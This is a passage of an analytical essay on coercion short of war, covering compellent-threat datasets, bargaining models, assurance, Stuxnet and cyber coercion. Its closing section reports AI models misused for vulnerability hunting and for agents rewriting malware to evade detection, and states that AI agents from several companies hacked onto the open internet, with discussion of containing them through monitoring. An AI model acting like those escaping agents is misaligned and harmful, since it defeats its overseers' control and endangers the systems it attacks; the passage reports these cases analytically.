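# Coercion short of war by a technologically dominant state against defiant states

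## Why weak states refuse the demands of strong ones

Coercion, in international politics, means threatening or imposing harm to get another state to do or not do something, while leaving it the choice. Rulers have always practised it, but its modern theory dates from the 1960s, when the American economist Thomas Schelling began to treat threats as a form of bargaining. Governments now have new means of coercion. They can freeze another state's foreign reserves, sabotage its machinery through its own computers, read and publish its secrets, or cut it off from the advanced chips that run artificial intelligence. A state far ahead in all of these might hope to make small, defiant states comply without open war. The record of older tools gives some reason to doubt this, because the United States has been threatening much weaker states since the Second World War and they have refused surprisingly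 often.

### What counts as coercion

A state that tells its neighbour to hand over a fugitive or have its gas cut off is coercing it, because the neighbour can still refuse. Coercion can be deterrence, which is meant to stop a state from doing something it has not yet done, or compellence, which is meant to make a state change what it is already doing. *Coercion, Survival, and War* (Haun, 2015) opens with the Kuwait crisis of 1990–91, which involved both. After Iraq's army seized Kuwait, the United States sent aircraft, ships and troops to the Middle East to deter Saddam Hussein from going further. It also tried to compel him to leave Kuwait, first by imposing sanctions and then by setting a deadline of January 15, 1991. He stayed, and an American-led coalition drove his army out by brute force, which means taking or destroying something directly, without needing the target's consent.

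The gray zone covers hostile action short of open war, such as sabotage, hacking, theft, proxy attacks and harassment at sea. If a government's hackers rob a foreign bank and the government denies any involvement, it is acting in the gray zone, but it isn't necessarily coercing anyone, because it may only want the money.

Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence, for several reasons. The coercer has to make the first move, which makes the threat less believable. The target has to back down in public. People also tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new. The two aims can also conflict. Pauly points out in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that demanding North Korea's nuclear disarmament is compellence, and that pressing for it can undermine the deterrence that keeps the peninsula peaceful.

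Monteiro (2013), in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, argued that a superpower with no equal will keep clashing with "recalcitrant minor powers", weak states that reject its demands, cannot deter it themselves and have no great power to protect them. By this definition North Korea, though poor, stopped being a minor power when it got nuclear weapons. The position of minor powers is one of "extreme self-help", which gives them strong reason to arm in secret, with nuclear weapons if they can. Fear of that outcome may then lead the superpower to strike first. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), counted the United States at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War ended. Those twenty-two years made up less than a tenth of the country's history but included more than a quarter of its time at war. If Monteiro is right, a dominant state can expect repeated small wars, and much of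 the appeal of a technological lead lies in the hope of getting its way without fighting them.

### The record of threats

Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, compiled the largest count of compellent threats. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 episodes in which a state demanded that another change the material status quo and threatened military force if it did not. It excludes threats between states already at war, threats against rebels or terrorists, and cases where the challenger had already seized what it wanted, since the target could then comply by doing nothing. The comparisons below treat only full compliance as success, so a threat does not count as successful if the target refused and the challenger then took its objective by force.

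| Type of threat | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 87 (41.4%) |
| Challenger outspent the target on its military | 163 | 59 (36.2%) |
| Challenger did not outspend the target | 47 | 28 (59.6%) |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 6 (18.2%) |
| Challenger had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 81 (45.8%) |
| Challenger mobilised or displayed its forces | 162 | 81 (50.0%) |
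| Challenger made no such display | 48 | 6 (12.5%) |

Challengers with the bigger military budget did worse, but this doesn't show that buying weapons weakens a threat, because governments choose when to threaten and what to demand. A weak state presumably threatens a stronger one only when it has a special reason to expect compliance or wants little, while a strong state can threaten casually and demand a lot. Sechser treated these two-way comparisons as a first look, not a substitute for an analysis that controls for other factors. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the simple view that more power brings more compliance.

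The nuclear rows are relevant because the bomb was an earlier, enormous technological lead. Sechser found that of the six successes by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones, only the Soviet threat to France during the Suez crisis of 1956 could plausibly have invoked nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann, in *Standoffs*, concluded from more than 200 compellent threats that nuclear states compel no better than others. They argue that a nuclear threat is not believable when the challenger's own survival is not at stake, because carrying it out would do the challenger too much harm. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, do expect a large advantage in nuclear damage to help in some crises, but even by their count nuclear compellence failed seven times in ten.

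Haun studied the cases that matter most for a dominant state, thirty crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. American leaders chose coercion over brute force in twenty-three of them. They achieved their core objectives in twenty of the thirty, but often had to fight to do so. When they tried threats alone, before any violence, the threats failed in thirteen of nineteen cases. In five of the twelve coercion cases since the Cold War, they abandoned coercion for brute force: against Iraq in 1991, 1998 and 2003, Afghanistan in 2001 and Libya in 2011.

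Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain assembled a further dataset, of American compellent threats from 1945 to 2007. In the dissertation behind it, Pfundstein, in *Credibility is Not Enough*, found that the United States threatened more often after the Cold War and succeeded less. The success rates in her later book are 55 percent during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of that book, noted that they rest on nineteen cases, eleven before the break and eight after. He disputed three of the early successes:

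- In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly made a nuclear threat to China over Korea, but no evidence shows that it ever reached Beijing.
- In 1970 American ships sailed to the Mediterranean as Syrian tanks invaded Jordan. Sechser thinks their purpose was to deter the Soviet Union, and that breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks.
- In 1972 the United States bombed Hanoi and Haiphong and got a peace agreement almost identical to one that North Vietnam had accepted three months earlier.

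Take those three away and the Cold War rate drops to 27 percent, about the same as the later one. Haun, for his part, treats Syria's retreat in 1970 as a case of successful coercion, so careful scholars can read the same week in opposite ways. With so few cases, a handful of such rulings moves the result by tens of points. That probably explains much of the spread reported by Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, who gives the success rate of American threats as 18, 29 or 31 percent depending on who is counting. No count puts it near half, apart from the Cold War figure that Sechser took apart. (These are all military threats. Economic sanctions have a separate record, with disputes of its own.)

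### Three explanations

Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that targets refuse a demand because of the demands that might follow. In his model, a coercer demands a share *x* of a good that belongs to the target and is worth 1. The target either hands over that share or fights a winner-take-all war, which the coercer wins with probability *p*. War reduces the coercer's payoff by *c* and the target's by *t*. Fighting is therefore worth 1 − *p* − *t* to the target, so it will accept any demand up to *p* + *t*. A coercer that knows *t* demands exactly *p* + *t* and gets it. With full knowledge, threats never fail, and a more powerful coercer demands more but is no more likely to succeed.

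Coercion can fail when the coercer does not know the target's cost of war. Suppose the target may be tough, with a low cost *t*₁, or weak, with a higher cost *t*₂, and the coercer knows only the probability of each. It can demand *p* + *t*₁, which either kind of target will accept, or gamble on a larger demand that only a weak target will accept. The gamble is worthwhile when the probability of facing a tough target is below (*t*₂ − *t*₁)/(*c* + *t*₂). If the two states expect another dispute later, a weak target that would have conceded in a single encounter has a new reason to refuse, because refusal makes it look tough and brings a smaller demand next time. The coercer must therefore lower its first demand to have it accepted.

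Power makes a coercer more willing to gamble on a demand that only a weak target would accept. Suppose war would cost the coercer 0.04 of the value in dispute, a tough target 0.02 and a weak one 0.06. The coercer then gambles whenever it thinks the chance that the target is tough is below 0.4. If every level of that chance is equally likely beforehand, the first threat fails 8 percent of the time. If a better army halves the coercer's cost and raises the target's costs by half, the threshold rises to about 0.55 and the failure rate to about 15 percent. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) adds that strong challengers tend to underestimate how much yielding would damage a target's reputation, and so fail to reduce their demands or offer enough compensation.

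One example is Finland's refusal of Soviet demands in the autumn of 1939. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a future German attack, so he demanded a naval base at Hankö, a new border on the Karelian isthmus and islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns fought for more than three months and then ceded more than he had first asked for, after perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers had died.

Haun would explain Finland's refusal more simply, by the fact that Stalin was demanding homeland territory. He argues that a weak state resists when the concession itself would end its sovereignty or bring down its rulers, and that no threat will persuade leaders to agree to their own demise while they have some means to resist. Superpowers often meet this kind of resistance because they are strong. A state that could gain a great deal by war will settle for coercion only if coercion also yields a great deal,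 so it makes heavy demands, which are the ones that threaten the target's survival. Haun thinks targets refuse because of the danger they face in the present crisis, rather than out of worry about future ones.

The end of the Kuwait crisis offers a test. On the eve of the ground war Saddam accepted a Soviet plan under which his army would leave Kuwait over twenty-one days and the sanctions would lapse. President George H. W. Bush gave him forty-eight hours instead, and he refused. He was giving up Kuwait either way, so concern for his reputation abroad explains little of why he accepted one plan and refused the other. The shorter deadline would have forced his army to abandon its heavy weapons and prepared defences, leaving Iraq's southern border open and Saddam humiliated in front of his enemies at home. The Shia and Kurdish revolts that followed the war suggest that he had judged those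 enemies correctly. This favours Haun, though not cleanly, because an army that has left its tanks behind is also less able to resist the next demand. The case is also an awkward test of threats because the White House by then feared that coercion might succeed, which would have left Iraq's best divisions intact.

The two explanations are hard to separate in the 1930s cases. Haun acknowledges that Czechoslovakia gave up homeland territory to Germany under threat, and that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave up theirs to the Soviet Union. All four lost their independence within a year of conceding. Finland refused and was defeated, but kept its independence. Five cases from one decade can't settle much, but they do show how a demand that a state could survive may lead to one that ends its independence.

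Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* (2016) argues that since the late Cold War the United States has reduced the sacrifices it makes to use force. It relies on volunteers and contractors instead of conscripts, air power and drones instead of ground troops, and borrowing instead of war taxes, and it shares the burden with allies. Targets therefore believe that it will strike but doubt that it will keep fighting, because a state that risks little by making a threat reveals little about how much it would endure. Saddam Hussein in 1991 and the Libyan leader Muammar Gadhafi in 2011 both expected the Americans, in her phrase, to "drop a few bombs and go home".

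The evidence partly supports this argument. In Sechser's data, threats accompanied by a visible mobilisation succeeded four times as often as threats without one, which fits the idea that a state conveys resolve by accepting burdens and risks. The Soviet Union also gave way in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the risk to Washington was extremely high (though President Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba). But in 2003 Saddam refused even after the United States assembled an invasion army, a far more expensive threat than air strikes. The recount of her Cold War cases also weakens the argument, because it removes the better record that threats with greater burdens and risks should have produced.

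Sechser's review also argues that if force were really cheap, the superpower could keep using it indefinitely, and its targets would have no reason to doubt its staying power. Long ground campaigns remain expensive, and President Obama said openly that he would send no ground troops to Libya, which Gadhafi understood. So targets probably do doubt American endurance, as Pfundstein Chamberlain says, but cheap weapons are a poor explanation for that doubt. The disagreement matters for newer tools. In Pfundstein Chamberlain's view, a means of punishment that costs its user almost nothing will impress nobody. Amy Zegart, whom Sechser cites, argues instead that drones make American threats more credible because a government can so easily keep using them.

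### Not knowing and not trusting

The weak target that Sechser describes, which passes for tough, exploits what Powell (2006) calls an informational problem. Each side has private knowledge of its strength or payoffs and reasons to misstate it. Good intelligence would ease this problem, because a coercer that could read the target's cabinet minutes would know how much to demand.

A target may also refuse because nothing will force the coercer to keep its promises once the target has disarmed or withdrawn. This commitment problem can arise even when the target knows exactly what the coercer can do and believes that it means well today. Spying on the target does not help, because the target's doubt is about the coercer's future conduct.

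Some invented numbers show how the pieces fit together. Suppose the leaders of a small state value things as they stand at 100. A superpower demands something worth 60 to them, which would leave them with 40. If they hand it over, there is a probability *q* that a later demand follows and costs them another 100, their hold on power perhaps. Yielding is then worth 40 − 100*q* on average. If they refuse, the superpower punishes them with probability *r* and they end up at −25; otherwise they keep their 100. Refusing is worth 100 − 125*r*. They refuse when

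60 + 100*q* > 125*r*

If they fully trust the superpower to stop at one demand (*q* = 0), they refuse only when the chance of punishment, *r*, is below 0.48, so an even chance is enough to make them yield. If they think a second demand is as likely as not (*q* = 0.5), they refuse at any *r* below 0.88. At *q* = 0.65, yielding is worth −25, the same as certain punishment, so they refuse at any *r* below 1.

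Each explanation changes a different term. In Haun's, a demand that threatens the regime raises the 60. Once that number exceeds 125, the leaders refuse even if punishment is certain, whether or not they expect a second demand. The term *q* represents the fear of further demands. Pfundstein Chamberlain's argument concerns *r*, if *r* means the chance of decisive punishment. This chance may be low even when a superpower is certain to drop a few bombs.

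Harsher punishment can make the leaders yield. If it left them at −100, they would give way at *q* = 0.65 once *r* passed 0.625. But the steps that make punishment likelier or worse can also raise *q*. When *r* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.2, the left side is 80 and the right side is 87.5, so the leaders yield. Suppose the superpower then moves in more forces and begins to arm exiles. This raises *r* to 0.9, but it also persuades the leaders that the real aim is to remove them, which raises *q* to 0.6. The sides become 120 and 112.5, so the leaders refuse even though the threat is more credible. In this example, cutting *q* by ten percentage points does as much for compliance as raising *r* by eight.

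### Assurance

A coercer can lower *q* through assurance, a believable promise that a state which complies will be spared punishment and further demands. Schelling recognized that "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes that stopping will save him. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that scholars have neglected assurance because they took it to be automatic. Punishment burdens the coercer too, so they saw no reason for it to punish a state that had already given in. In his 2025 book, Pauly calls the conflict between threat and assurance the assurance dilemma: what a coercer does to make its threat more believable makes its promise less so. American officials seem to give assurance little thought. In the National Security Strategy documents published since 1987, Pauly found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

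There is experimental evidence that strength makes a state's threats more credible and its promises of restraint less credible. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro gave 1,028 Americans a scenario set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands under Japanese administration and threatens to harass American forces if it refuses. Versions differed in whether China or the United States was stronger in the region, and in whether China had kept to a territorial deal with Vietnam for five years or had demanded more. On five-point scales, Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.4 points and lowered belief that China would show restraint after a concession by about 0.2. A record of keeping the Vietnam deal raised belief in that restraint by about 0.34 and did not change belief in the threat.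 It also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

Greater power still helped China on balance, because it added more credibility to the threat than it took from the promise. That counts against any strong claim that power backfires. Cebul and colleagues reply that their respondents began only half convinced that China would act, so the threat's credibility had room to grow. A superpower whose threats everyone already believes gains little from more strength and still loses trust. That seems right, but the experiment measured the opinions of citizens of the world's most powerful state, not those of a dictator who may lose his life if he guesses wrong.

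Their account of refusal also differs slightly from Sechser's. He argues that targets resist in order to look tough and discourage the next demand, while they argue that targets see nothing to gain from giving in because they expect another demand whatever they do. Iraq before 2003 seems to fit their account better. In the 1990s its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that Iraq had no guarantee against attack however far it complied with weapons inspectors, and in 2002–03 the Bush administration would not promise that Saddam could stay in power if he disarmed.

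Pauly traces the fear of punishment after compliance to three ordinary features of such disputes, and offers a remedy for each. First, a target often faces several demands at once, so if it gives way on one, it still faces the same penalty over the others. The coercer can address this by tying a separate penalty to each demand. Second, the target may face several coercers, any of which could punish it independently. The main coercer can show that it has the others under control. Third, a concession can reveal past misconduct and invite fresh threats, as when a state admits to a secret weapons programme. The coercer can show beforehand what it already knows, so that a confession reveals nothing new. In this case good intelligence helps with trust, because it removes one of the target's reasons to fear what follows a confession.

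None of these measures stops a superpower from changing its mind. In 2003 Gadhafi repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his overthrow, and he then dismantled his nuclear programme. Eight years later the United States intervened militarily against his regime, and he was dead by the end of the year. Cebul and colleagues count Libya in 2003 among the successes of assurance and add that Washington arguably broke its word in 2011. In their experiment, people were more willing to concede when a single earlier agreement had been kept for five years. The Libyan agreement gives governments weighing later American promises a reason to be less willing.

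## Stuxnet and what cyber attacks can compel

Iran did not follow Libya's example. It suspended uranium enrichment in 2003 but resumed it at its Natanz plant in 2006, and the United States feared that the work would lead to a bomb. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) reports that President George W. Bush saw two bad choices: supporting an Israeli air strike, or continuing talks that might fail and would do little to calm Israel in the meantime. He reportedly told his staff that he badly needed a third option, and US Strategic Command suggested a cyber operation.

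American and Israeli agencies then wrote Stuxnet, malicious software that made the centrifuges at Natanz, the machines that concentrate the uranium, spin at damaging speeds. The control room saw recordings of normal readings, and managers blamed the breakages on human error. In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company found the software on computers far from Natanz, where it had apparently spread by accident.

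Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iranian centrifuges often broke, but not usually in such numbers.

Opinions differ widely on how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program. Some officials in the Obama administration put the delay at eighteen months to two years, according to NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*, while some analysts point to how quickly the plant recovered. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She judged the 2009 version of Stuxnet neither very effective nor well timed, and thought it may even have left Iran better off.

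*IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) put low-enriched uranium production at Natanz at 116 kilograms a month in mid-2010 and 133 kilograms a month that autumn, while the number of centrifuges running rose from 3,772 to 4,816. Output per centrifuge fell by about ten percent, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many ran on an average day. In November the whole plant stopped enriching for up to a week, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond could only speculate that Stuxnet was the cause. Iran had by then made a total of 3,183 kilograms. The Cato Institute gives the stockpile as 839 kilograms in 2008 and 8,271 in 2013. Iran therefore added about 5,100 kilograms after the attack, more than twice what it had added in the two years or so before.

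Analysts and officials disagree partly about what Stuxnet delayed. In February 2011 Albright's think tank, the Institute for Science and International Security, concluded that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but not the growth of the uranium stock, the Iran Times reported. The institute thought the loss might still hurt, because Iran may have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. With 9,000 installed, perhaps 1,000 broken in routine use and 1,000 lost to Stuxnet, Iran could have built only 1,000 to 4,000 more. But in January 2013 Iran told inspectors that it would install more than 3,000 of a better model. An official who compared Natanz with the plant Iran had hoped to have by then could reasonably speak of a long delay. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who studied the attack in detail, looked at the enrichment rate and saw at most a temporary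 slowdown.

### Sabotage without a demand

Stuxnet was sabotage, which is closer to brute force than to coercion. It worked without Iran's consent and, for a time, without Iran's knowledge. To compel a state, an attacker has to let it know who is causing the harm, what they want, and that the harm will stop if the state complies. Iran could not have responded to a demand if its managers were blaming their own technicians for the broken centrifuges.

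After 2010 Iran knew who had attacked it and what they wanted. The head of its atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that "Westerners" had sent the virus, and several UN Security Council resolutions had already demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. But Iran had no reason to think that the sabotage would end if it complied, because governments that would not admit to the attack could hardly promise to call it off.

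Harm affects a target's choice only if it depends on the target's answer. In the earlier example, yielding was worth 40 − 100*q* to the leaders of a small state and refusing was worth 100 − 125*r*, where *q* was the chance of a further demand and *r* the chance of punishment. If secret sabotage now reduces their payoff by 20 whatever they do, yielding falls to 20 − 100*q* and refusing to 80 − 125*r*. The gap between the two is unchanged, so the leaders make the same choice as before.

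Iran agreed to freeze parts of its nuclear programme only in November 2013, more than three years after Stuxnet was exposed. By then its uranium stock had more than doubled and sanctions had become much harsher. This timing gives little support to writers who credit Stuxnet with helping to bring Iran to the negotiating table.

Stuxnet may have had more effect on Israel than on Iran. Bush's immediate problem was that Israel wanted to bomb Natanz, and a secret operation that broke centrifuges gave him an alternative to offer. Aanonsen describes how Jason Healey and Robert Jervis generalised the idea as "pressure release", in which a government under pressure to act uses a cyber attack instead of bombs. Israel did not bomb Natanz in those years, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to Stuxnet.

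### Iran's replies

Iran built up its own hacking forces after Stuxnet. In 2012 Iranian hackers destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. In 2012 and 2013 they kept several American financial institutions from running their normal services by flooding their computers with traffic. They also attacked Las Vegas Sands, a casino company, months after its owner, Sheldon Adelson, publicly urged the United States to bomb Iran instead of negotiating.

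Stuxnet probably explains why Iran invested in hackers better than it explains whom they attacked. Aanonsen notes that some analysts explain the bank attacks as retaliation for Stuxnet and others as retaliation for American sanctions. The dates fit both explanations, since by 2012 Iran had known about Stuxnet for two years and was also under heavy new sanctions. The targets seem to fit sanctions better, because banks carry out financial sanctions and a rival's oil company stands to gain when Iranian oil leaves the market. Neither has anything to do with centrifuges. The attack on the casino had a separate trigger.

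Iran's attacks don't seem to have changed American policy either, and both sides kept attacking. In June 2019, after attacks on oil tankers and an American drone, President Trump turned down an air strike on Iran, and on the same day US Cyber Command attacked Iranian intelligence and missile-control computers. In 2020 Iranian hackers interfered with Israeli water systems, and Israel disrupted the computers of an Iranian port. Aanonsen also lists a second Israeli cyber attack that destroyed centrifuges at Natanz, in 2021. By the start of 2022, more than fifty operations between Iran and its two opponents were publicly known. For a decade, Iran and its opponents used cyber attacks to hurt each other. None of the three governments treated these attacks as war, and the dispute over enrichment continued.

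### Why cyber threats are hard to make

Stuxnet was a secret attack, but a government could also openly threaten a cyber attack unless the target gives way. Scholars, including Borghard and Lonergan (2017) in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, have applied coercion theory to such threats at length, and most doubt that they would work.

The main problem with threatening a cyber attack is that the threat can help the target prevent it. An air force can name the bridge it threatens to bomb because the owners can't do much about it, but hackers who threaten to switch off a particular power station tell its owners where to look. According to an article in Lawfare, owners who find the intruders can cancel stolen passwords, repair the flaw that let them in and delete their software. The attacker can keep its threat vague, but then the target has less reason to believe it.

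Suppose, generously, that a cyber attack could do as much harm as the punishment in the earlier example, and that six times out of ten a specific warning lets the target find and close the attacker's way in. The chance of punishment, *r*, is then 0.4, so the expected harm from refusing, 125*r*, is 50. The leaders will refuse a demand if complying would do them a harm of 60, even if they are sure that no second demand will follow.

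The harm from cyber attacks is also often limited or unpredictable, and an article in War on the Rocks lists both among the reasons for doubting cyber coercion. The harm is often temporary too. Iran replaced its broken centrifuges within months. But temporary harm ought to help a coercer in one respect, because the coercer can offer to undo it. Ransomware gangs rely on this when they lock a company's files and sell back the key.

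Secrecy also makes it hard to tell what an attacker wants. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer studied five Russian operations against Ukraine, none of which Russia acknowledged. Some analysts read Russia's two attacks on Ukraine's power grid as a warning to the United States and NATO about escalation, others as a reminder to Ukraine of its own weakness. Some read NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, as a warning to foreign companies not to do business in Ukraine, others as an attempt to undermine faith in public institutions. These specialists had time and forensic reports and still disagreed about the message, so a government in a crisis will struggle to interpret it too.

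Cyber attacks can still be useful to a strong state. Lindsay argues from the Stuxnet case that they slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, because a serious attack takes more skill than people assumed, and that they are most attractive when the attacker can deter a violent reply. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, cyber attacks by themselves "can neither conquer nor effectively compel". On this view they work best alongside force. The blackout in Caracas, for instance, accompanied a raid to seize Venezuela's president and was not used to make Venezuela meet a demand.

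Those who doubt that cyber threats can compel should perhaps compare them with the record of other threats. American military threats also fail more often than not, so a new tool that usually fails would not be unusual.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer looks for the problem earlier, in the work of hacking itself. A hacker has to find a flaw in a system that somebody else designed, get in unseen, stay there, and make the system do something its owners don't want. This takes effort, and he argues that the effort forces a trade-off between three things:

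- Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- Intensity is how badly the operation affects each target and how many targets it affects.
- Control is the attacker's hold over the system and over the consequences.

A cyber attack that gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. Hackers in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and are easier to catch. Hackers who want to do more damage have to enter more systems, or more sensitive ones, and any of the victims may notice. Stuxnet was intense and mostly controlled, but it took five years to develop, and a state can't count on having that long in a crisis.

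Maschmeyer's best comparison is between two operations by the same Russian military hackers using much the same code. They spent about six months on NotPetya, which spread by itself and escaped their control. They then spent twelve months on a successor, BadRabbit, which spread only when somebody clicked on a fake software update, and whose encryption they could reverse. BadRabbit was far better controlled, but it reached only about 200 targets, most of them in Russia. Maschmeyer could not detect anything it achieved for Moscow. By the time it struck, Ukraine's association agreement with the European Union, which Russia had set out to prevent, was already in full force.

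The hackers did not put speed first in any of his five cases, so the cases do not test the prediction that speed reduces both intensity and control. The American attack on Iran's missile computers in 2019 may be a better example of a rushed operation. Cyber Command prepared it in weeks, and its known effects were far smaller than Stuxnet's.

Healey (2022) accepts that the trade-offs are real but thinks Maschmeyer concludes too much from them. One operation can hit many systems, the effects of repeated operations can add up, and states have so far been unwilling to take the greatest risks. A government that feared for its survival might accept a loss of control that Russia tried to avoid in 2017. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Both could be right, since a desperate government may well use cyber operations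 even if they work badly.

Some of the slowness may also come from habit. Another War on the Rocks article attributes it to the way US Cyber Command is organised, which the command inherited from the National Security Agency, an intelligence service used to operations that unfold over months or years. According to the article, operations that could help within hours take weeks because of how the command trains its people and who has the authority to act.

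### Pressure without a threat

The American scholars Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett reject the idea that cyber operations have to work through threats. In Fischerkeller's version of the case, as Lonergan (2022) summarises it, rivals in cyberspace are in constant contact, so trying to deter each intrusion with a threat is hopeless. A state should therefore operate all the time, taking small advantages and denying them to others. Over the years, the rivals will learn from each other's behaviour what each will tolerate, and settle into an "agreed competition" without negotiating one. Harknett and Max Smeets go further and argue that such campaigns can shift the balance of power on their own, without military violence.

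Using cyber attacks only to weaken a rival, without making threats, avoids most of the problems with cyber threats. The attacker reveals nothing in advance, and the rival doesn't need to understand why it was attacked. American strategy moved in this direction in 2018, when Cyber Command adopted a policy it calls persistent engagement.

Maschmeyer names long, low-stakes competition between very unequal adversaries, such as a dominant state and a small one, as one of the two settings in which cyber operations should be most useful. Russia's conflict with Ukraine met most of the conditions he lists, yet several years of operations made no measurable contribution to Russia's goals. He suggests that success may take decades, which would make it very hard to prove.

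The tacit understandings that Fischerkeller expects concern how much hacking each side will tolerate, not whether one side complies with the other's demands. The exchange between Iran and its opponents after 2012 looks much like one of these understandings. Steady pressure might leave Iran poorer or further from a bomb, but it gives Iran's leaders no particular reason to stop enriching uranium.

### What AI changes

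Artificial intelligence has already sped up the early stages of an attack. Two undergraduates at a Chinese university had Anthropic's Claude models search network equipment software for flaws around the clock. In one month they found more than a dozen possible "zero-days", flaws unknown to the maker, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026). Writing the code to exploit one complex system used to take skilled people months.

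That case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In another case, a group whose methods match those of Russian state espionage used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware. When one had, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion gang went from one stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

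So AI loosens the limit on speed and lets a few people attack many targets at once. It is less clear whether it makes the worst attacks easier. Most of these operations stole data, and attacking common office and cloud software is different from sabotaging the machinery of a particular enrichment plant, which Stuxnet's makers spent years simulating. The closest the ShinyHunters cases came to physical damage was the hackers' claim that they could control electric car charging in the homes of an energy company's customers. But none of the hackers in the report used Anthropic's most capable models, and a leading state would have access to better models than theirs.

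Control may even have got worse. In the months before September 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others hacked their way onto the open internet. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, interviewed security specialists who thought that familiar methods, such as monitoring agents and limiting what they may do, could manage the danger. One of them, the former American cybersecurity official Matt Hartman, added that these controls reduce capability and speed. This is very similar to Maschmeyer's trade-off, although Hartman was talking about containing agents, not attacking anyone.

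A model that finds software flaws for an intruder can also find them for the company that wrote the software, and Maschmeyer expected in 2021 that AI would help defenders to spot intruders as much as it helped attackers to map networks. Anthropic now thinks that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because a capable attacker can in theory evade new detections faster than defenders can deploy them. That applies most clearly to defences that look for known code. Defenders who watch for odd behaviour, or who keep important machinery off shared networks, should be less vulnerable. Anthropic also caught these groups by watching how they used its models, which it could not do with an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computers.

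AI also weakens one reason to think that cyber attacks favour the strong. Lindsay argued in 2013 that they do, partly because a serious attack required so much skill. In November 2025 Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used AI to run much of an espionage operation. By September 2026 the company had found criminals and lone activists working in the same way. A small state that suffers an attack like Stuxnet could probably now retaliate much sooner than Iran did, and would have more targets to choose from, because richer countries depend more on computers. The other part of Lindsay's argument still holds, since a stronger military can make a small state hesitate to retaliate.

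The spread of skill also makes attacks harder to attribute. Stuxnet was so elaborate that only a few governments could have made it. Anthropic says that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation, and Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, also found that technical skill is a poorer guide to the danger a group poses than investigators had assumed. A state can therefore hide its role more easily, but it has to do more to show that an attack is its own when it wants its demand understood.

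A state could openly claim a cyber attack and say what it wants. Extortion gangs routinely announce themselves, name a price and promise not to publish what they stole. Their victims can usually afford the price and survive. A government told to give up its nuclear programme or its leader faces a different sort of demand, and better hacking does not reduce what it is being asked to give up.

In the earlier example, the attacker had one way into the target's systems, which the target closes six times out of ten after a warning, so the attacker had a 0.4 chance of carrying out its threat. If AI gives the attacker three ways in, and the target's chances of closing them are independent, at least one survives with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. The expected harm from refusing rises from 50 to 98, and leaders who are certain there will be no second demand now give way. The self-destroying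 threat is therefore largely an engineering problem, because an attacker with enough spare ways in can reveal one and still have a credible threat.

Leaders who see a 0.5 chance of a second demand expect to lose 110 by yielding, so they still refuse. Five ways into their systems would barely be enough to make them yield. If they put the chance of another demand at 0.65 or more, no number of ways in would be enough. The more ways in there are, the more likely the target is to find one before it receives any threat. Leaders who discover foreign software in their power stations during a dispute about centrifuges will probably conclude that the state that put it there has aims beyond the centrifuges.

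## Sanctions on Iran and the slide into war

Financial sanctions avoid some of the problems with cyber threats. A government can usually announce them without giving the target a way to stop them, the target knows who is responsible, and the harm can end once the target complies. The United States first imposed sanctions on Iran in 1979. A much heavier set preceded a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Even heavier sanctions began in 2018, followed by bombing and a naval blockade. By early December 2026, this pressure had produced only one further agreement, which collapsed within weeks.

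### How financial sanctions work

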